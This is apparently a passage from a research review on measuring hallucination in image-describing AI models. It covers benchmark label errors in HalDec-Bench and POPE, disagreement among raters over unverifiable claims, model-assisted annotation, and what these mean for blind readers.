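These correlations are about as high as those between two models' answers, and often higher. The substitute worked least well for Qwen3-VL, for which scores on Gemma 3's answers were a better guide (0.77). High correlations are also easier to get with this set of judges, because a 2B model and a 38B model will probably rank in the same order on almost any test, whereas choosing between two similar detectors is harder.

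Human-written errors are a poor guide to how well a detector will perform in absolute terms. Gemma 3 gave an acceptable label to 66% of the human-written answers but to only 46% to 57% of the models' answers. Errors that people write to be discoverable are also easier for a model to find. Requiring writers to make errors discoverable also favours conflicting claims over over-specific ones, because a rater could not discover that a claim about a dog's age is false.

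Model-written test data is still worth avoiding when the detector depends on the same model. One detector in the study uses the internal signals of LLaVA-NeXT. Adjusting its threshold on human-written answers raised its F1 by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the source of the test answers, while adjusting it on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered F1 slightly for every source. Answers from the other four models worked about as well as human-written ones, so the benefit came from using text that LLaVA-NeXT had not written.

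### Checking the labels again

Another way to test labels is to re-examine a sample. Saito and colleagues did this for HalDec-Bench, the 2026 test of detectors, and found that 97% of 539 sentences had the right label. This is weaker evidence than an outside audit because they were checking their own benchmark. They had also screened the raters on a pilot set of 100 images, inspected the raters' work in batches of about 200, and sent back batches that fell short.

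The effect of a 3% error rate in the labels depends on which labels are wrong. Only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences in the benchmark are labelled incorrect. If raters wrongly called 3% of its sentences incorrect, almost half of the "incorrect" labels would be mistaken, and even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 77%. The best real detector scored 75.8% on these sentences. If raters instead overlooked errors in 3% of the sentences, a perfect detector would still reach 98%.

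The second case is more likely, because the researchers applied a stricter review to sentences that raters had called incorrect than to the rest. But they don't report separate audit results for the two kinds of mistake or for each captioner. As captioners improve, a fixed rate of labelling mistakes becomes a larger problem.

Hu and colleagues label image descriptions automatically by comparing them with human-written ones. They had two volunteers check these labels against the images. Of 150 claims labelled supported, the volunteers confirmed 142, and the other 8 were unconfirmed or ambiguous. Of 150 sentences labelled contradicted, 139 did conflict with the image, 3 were correct but conflicted with the human description, and 8 were ambiguous. Chance-corrected agreement between the volunteers was 0.88 and 0.87. Because most of the answers were the same, this means the volunteers agreed roughly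 98% or 99% of the time. They were personal contacts of the researchers but didn't know which system had written each text.

The same two people sorted about 200 "generic" sentences (ones that neither support nor contradict the human description) from the ends of descriptions, half from the original model and half from the trained one. They judged only 4% of the original model's sentences and 5% of the trained model's to be visually incorrect, and called most of the rest filler. The only other category was for correct details that the human description had left out, so no category covered claims that the image can't confirm or refute, such as "The dog is a three-year-old rescue."

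### When raters can answer "uncertain"

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave its raters that missing option. The study compares sets of model-written captions used to train image generators. Seven unpaid volunteers made 217 judgments on 137 single claims, without knowing which captions the claims came from. They first checked whether the caption made the claim, then judged the claim against the image with the caption hidden.

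| Source of the captions | Judgments | Yes | Uncertain | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 111 | 87 | 22 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47 | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| PixelProse | 39 | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

In five other judgments, the raters said that the claim was not visual or gave no answer. In total, they chose "uncertain" 46 times and "no" 9 times. Without the "uncertain" option, they would have had to accept or reject 21% of the claims on little evidence.

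Two large models judged claims from the same sets of captions and could also answer "uncertain". The rates that Oh and colleagues report imply that the models did so for only about 1% to 3% of claims. The human raters saw a different mix of claims, with extra ones about counts and lettering, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Oh and colleagues conclude that their raters' judgments match the models', with agreement of about 85%. That figure is based on just 43 claims with a settled human answer, and has a standard error of about 10 points, or a margin of error of nearly 20. Those 43 claims probably exclude many that people found hardest.

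Raters were often unsure about lighting claims, such as "It is late afternoon". In the researchers' own captions, they said "yes" to 6 of 13 and "no" to none, so at least five of the other seven answers must have been "uncertain". Claims about the camera angle were much easier to judge, and raters accepted 30 of 33 across all the captions.

### Where raters disagree

These results suggest that over-specific claims cause much of the disagreement among raters. The volunteers who checked claims already sorted as supported or contradicted agreed almost perfectly. SHEEP's raters, who had to decide for themselves which claims were unverifiable and count those as errors, agreed on only 70% of random answers. Older studies fit this pattern. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues found that raters agreed least on "neutral", and many of the disagreements over M-HalDetect's labels were between "accurate" and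 "analysis".

Text length could also explain the gap between 70% and 99%, because raters have more chances to disagree on a longer text, whatever kind of claim it contains. The volunteers judged one claim or sentence at a time, while SHEEP's raters judged whole answers. If two raters disagree on 3.5% of claims, independently from one claim to the next, they will both accept a correct ten-claim answer only about 70% of the time.

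"Uncertain" is also a broader category than over-specific because, like the "unknown" label in HalDec-Bench, it includes things too small to make out. HalDec-Bench's remaining labels may have proved so reliable partly because it leaves out the "unknown" sentences. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that captions "may look hallucinated to some annotators, while they do not to others".

There is a good case that over-specific claims are a major source of disagreement among raters, but none of these studies isolates their effect. Researchers could test this directly by having raters judge single claims and choose between "the image shows this is false", "the image can't settle this" and "I can't tell", then reporting agreement for each answer. If raters agreed well on the second answer, researchers would have less reason to merge it with the first or discard it.

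### Label errors in POPE

Some labels are wrong even for a question as simple as whether an object is in a photo. POPE, the yes-or-no test from 2023, takes its answers from COCO's object labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine POPE's 500 images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for every question.

They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had, for example, labelled parsley as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. In the wrong "no" answers, the annotators had mostly overlooked things that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

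The ambiguous cases are mostly disagreements over what a word means. For example, COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. These cases are not over-specific claims, because no relevant detail is missing from the photo.

The wrong "yes" labels penalise caution. If a model correctly says that there is no broccoli, POPE counts a missed object. Correcting the labels therefore changed the ranking of the 17 models tested:

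| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | Rank by F1, original labels | Rank by F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54% | 1 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 52% | 7 | 16 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41% | 14 | 4 |

The models that said "yes" most often fell in the ranking, and those that said it less often rose. Fewer than five points separated first and last place in the original scores, so small changes could move a model several places. Even so, a developer who chose a model by its POPE score might have picked one that was more likely to say an object was there.

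Label errors also distort the measured performance of detectors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and estimates how reliable each answer is. On POPE, 234 of these quick answers were wrong according to the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them are right, 41 are removed as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. For one of the two models tested, the correction alone raised the AUROC of the reliability estimate from 80.5% to 89.6%. CHAIR relies partly on the same COCO labels, so where parsley is labeled as broccoli, it will not count a mention of broccoli as a hallucination.

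### Help from models

A model could point out errors that raters miss. When TLDR, the reward model that scores every token, highlighted suspect words, annotators corrected captions more than three times as fast, but they may have trusted the highlights without checking them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate human raters were on a task without images. People recruited online used web searches to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a model built for the same task 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the majority vote for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the model or the raters achieved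 alone.

The researchers then gave groups of raters different amounts of help with the difficult sentences. Showing the model's search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from about 69% to 73%. Adding its reasoning and verdict gave no significant improvement, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Compared with raters who had no help, those who saw everything did much better when the model's verdict was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, even though the software had warned them that it could be misleading. Raters who saw only the evidence improved when the model was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

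In a later round, after practice, unassisted raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. The evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Highlighting a word in a caption gives the rater a verdict, so these results are a reason to be careful with TLDR's highlights. Raters may mark a correct phrase as wrong because the model flagged it, or skim the phrases it didn't flag. For images, the closest equivalent to "evidence only" might be to enlarge the part of the picture that a claim is about and let the rater decide. That is untested here, and it wouldn't help with a claim like "the dog is a rescue", because no part of the picture is relevant to it.

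Sending only the uncertain cases to people is also harder with images. It works if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was for Jain and colleagues. But detectors barely separate correct from incorrect sentences by the newest captioners, so many errors would never reach a person. The models in Oh and colleagues' audit tended not to answer "uncertain", which also suggests that errors would be missed.

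### Readers who cannot see the image

The people in these studies could compare the text with a picture or look for evidence on the web. A blind person reading a description of a photo often can't do either, and has to judge the description by whether it sounds plausible. This is a poor test of accuracy, since in HalDec-Bench a language model rated the incorrect sentences as more probable, on average, than the correct ones.

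Hu and colleagues warn about over-trust, which is a particular concern when descriptions are used for assistance. In their preference study, five volunteers ranked descriptions of 100 images and put those from the newly trained model first in 78% of cases, partly for their fuller coverage. The study can't show whether over-trust happens, because readers who prefer fuller descriptions may still miss errors in them.

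A blind reader has some ways to check a description. Someone who took the photo at home knows whether they own a cat and how old the dog is, and would catch both errors immediately. With a stranger's photo, the reader can ask the same model or another one a direct question, such as whether there is a cat on the sofa. But the reader first has to suspect that the claim about the cat is wrong, and both models may misread the same part of the picture.

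When a model makes an over-specific claim, such as that a dog is "three years old", it is more useful to ask the model what in the photo shows the dog's age. If it can point only to a grey muzzle, the reader has reason to doubt the claim. But the model could also invent a reason, which the reader couldn't check either.
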